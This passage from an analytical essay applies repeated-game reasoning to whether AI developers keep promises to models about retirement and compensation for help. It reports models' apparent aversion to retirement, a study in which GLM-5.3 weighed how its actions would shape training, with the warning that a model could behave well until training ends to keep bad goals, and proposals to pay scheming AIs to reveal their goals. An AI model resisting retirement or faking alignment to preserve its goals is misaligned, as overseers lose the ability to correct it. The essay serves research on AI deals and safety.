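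It is hard to separate these explanations using the interviews, because a model's answers depend heavily on who is asking. Sonnet 3.6 was neutral with Anthropic's staff, but Mowshowitz quotes a user who found that it reacted to the same news with pain and fear. Mowshowitz doubts that either reaction is the real one. Anthropic accepts that a model's answers may depend on its trust in the company.

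A model could also be averse to retirement without distrusting its developer, just as a person can dislike retiring and still deal honestly with an employer. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models on different accounts of what happened to their predecessors, then compare how honestly they behave when honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

### Training data as a record

In the pension game, players had to know what earlier players had done. A language model gets this kind of information mainly from its training data, and people disagree about how much it can learn there. Mowshowitz reports an exchange in which the programmer Simon Willison said that models know nothing about their development, use or deployment. Janus replied that the training data contain plenty of relevant information and that training leaves further traces. Mowshowitz adds that developers can tell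 a model whatever it doesn't know.

Unlike a pensioner's memory, training data usually reach back to the first models, so the theorems about players with limited memories matter less here. But the data stop at a certain date, and a developer normally trains a new model before retiring the old one. Opus 4.5 will retire in January 2027, but the newer Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so it cannot have learned in training how that retirement went.

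The delay weakens the developer's incentive. If the first model to learn of a breach is the nth one after it, the developer can meanwhile break its promises to several models that still trust it. Keeping promises is then better only when

k ≤ δⁿg.

At δ = 0.8 and g = 5, the largest sacrifice worth making to keep a promise falls from 4 to about 2.6 if the news does not arrive until three models later. Models that can search the web may find it sooner.

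A more serious weakness is that the developer selects the data and could leave out reports of promises it had broken. Outsiders also write about these events, and it would be difficult to remove every trace of a well-known scandal from billions of documents. But much of what outsiders write is rumour or fiction, and a model may not be able to tell which accounts are true.

### Whether a trained model is a player

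The players in these games act on their own aims, but a model's aims come largely from the developer's training. A developer that could make each new model as cooperative as it liked would not need a good reputation with any of them, and its only reasons to keep its promises would be the models' welfare and the wishes of users.

Anima Labs doubts that training can reliably make a model not mind retirement. Such training might make the model perform worse, which would tempt competing developers to skip it. Or it might teach the model to hide its aversion, which would then be harder to study. Both are conjectures, but the less training can guarantee a model's cooperation, the more the developer's record matters.

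A model doesn't need feelings to be a player in this sense. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that AIs only need to act as if they can make deals (*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*). A model's response to the developer's record may not even be deliberate. If reading about broken promises made a model less honest, as a harsh upbringing might do to a child, the developer would lose just as much as if the model had refused to cooperate on principle.

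In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its outputs might be used for training, so that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. They noticed this while reading transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted the model to reason this way, and the tests didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of the model's attempts to earn high scores during training.

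GLM-5.3 was protecting goals that it seemed to think its developer wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes it as worrying that "dishonest hacks could poison training data". This resembles giving forward, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well until training was over.

The finding is some evidence that models aren't just passive products of training, since GLM-5.3 sometimes took account of how training would change it. It isn't evidence that models respond to how developers treated their predecessors, because GLM-5.3's reasoning was about its own conduct, not its developer's.

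### Paying a model after it has helped

A developer might also compensate a model for help that the model could have refused to give. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to seize power. A developer could offer such an AI compensation for helping to make later, more dangerous AIs safe. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* also proposes that developers explain the situation to AIs and offer them alternatives to working for people.

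Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025) goes further, proposing that companies promise to compensate any AI that knowingly benefits them to its own detriment, even if nobody notices at the time. Investigators might find out much later, with the help of far more capable AIs. Companies should therefore save each model's weights, and ideally its prompts, so that they can later work out what they owe and compensate the model.

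By then the AI will probably be obsolete and have nothing left to offer. The case for paying it will be the same as the hitchhiker's case for paying the driver, and will depend on the AI having helped because it predicted payment. Models may be better able than most benefactors to predict this, because they have read so much of what people at these companies write. But they also have good reason for doubt, since developers control what they see and routinely test them in invented situations.

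Suppose an AI would lose 10 by revealing that its goals differ from its developer's, and the developer offers to pay it 30 later. If the AI cares only about its own payoff, it should accept only if it thinks the chance of payment is above one third. If nine out of ten such offers are tests with no payment behind them, the chance is at most 10%, and the developer would have to offer more than 100. Finnveden therefore suggests that companies never fake such offers. They could also choose a special phrase, block outsiders from using it, and never lie to a model in a message that contains it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that such a policy works only if the model believes the company has adopted it.

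Compensation would probably need an upper limit too. As *Being honest with AIs* notes, a company could hardly repay an AI that had given up an 80% chance of taking over the world. An AI with so much to gain from a takeover would have little selfish reason to accept what a company could afford.

The timing of the payment may be a bigger problem. While a company still depends on AIs whose goals it can't verify, paying what it owes helps it win their cooperation. Finnveden expects the best investigations to come once people have millions of superintelligent AIs whose goals they trust. But a company in that position no longer needs the trust of AIs with other goals, so δg is close to zero and a selfish company would not pay. Finnveden hopes that people will also have moral reasons to honour such promises. A law passed while the company still needed the help could give it another reason to pay.
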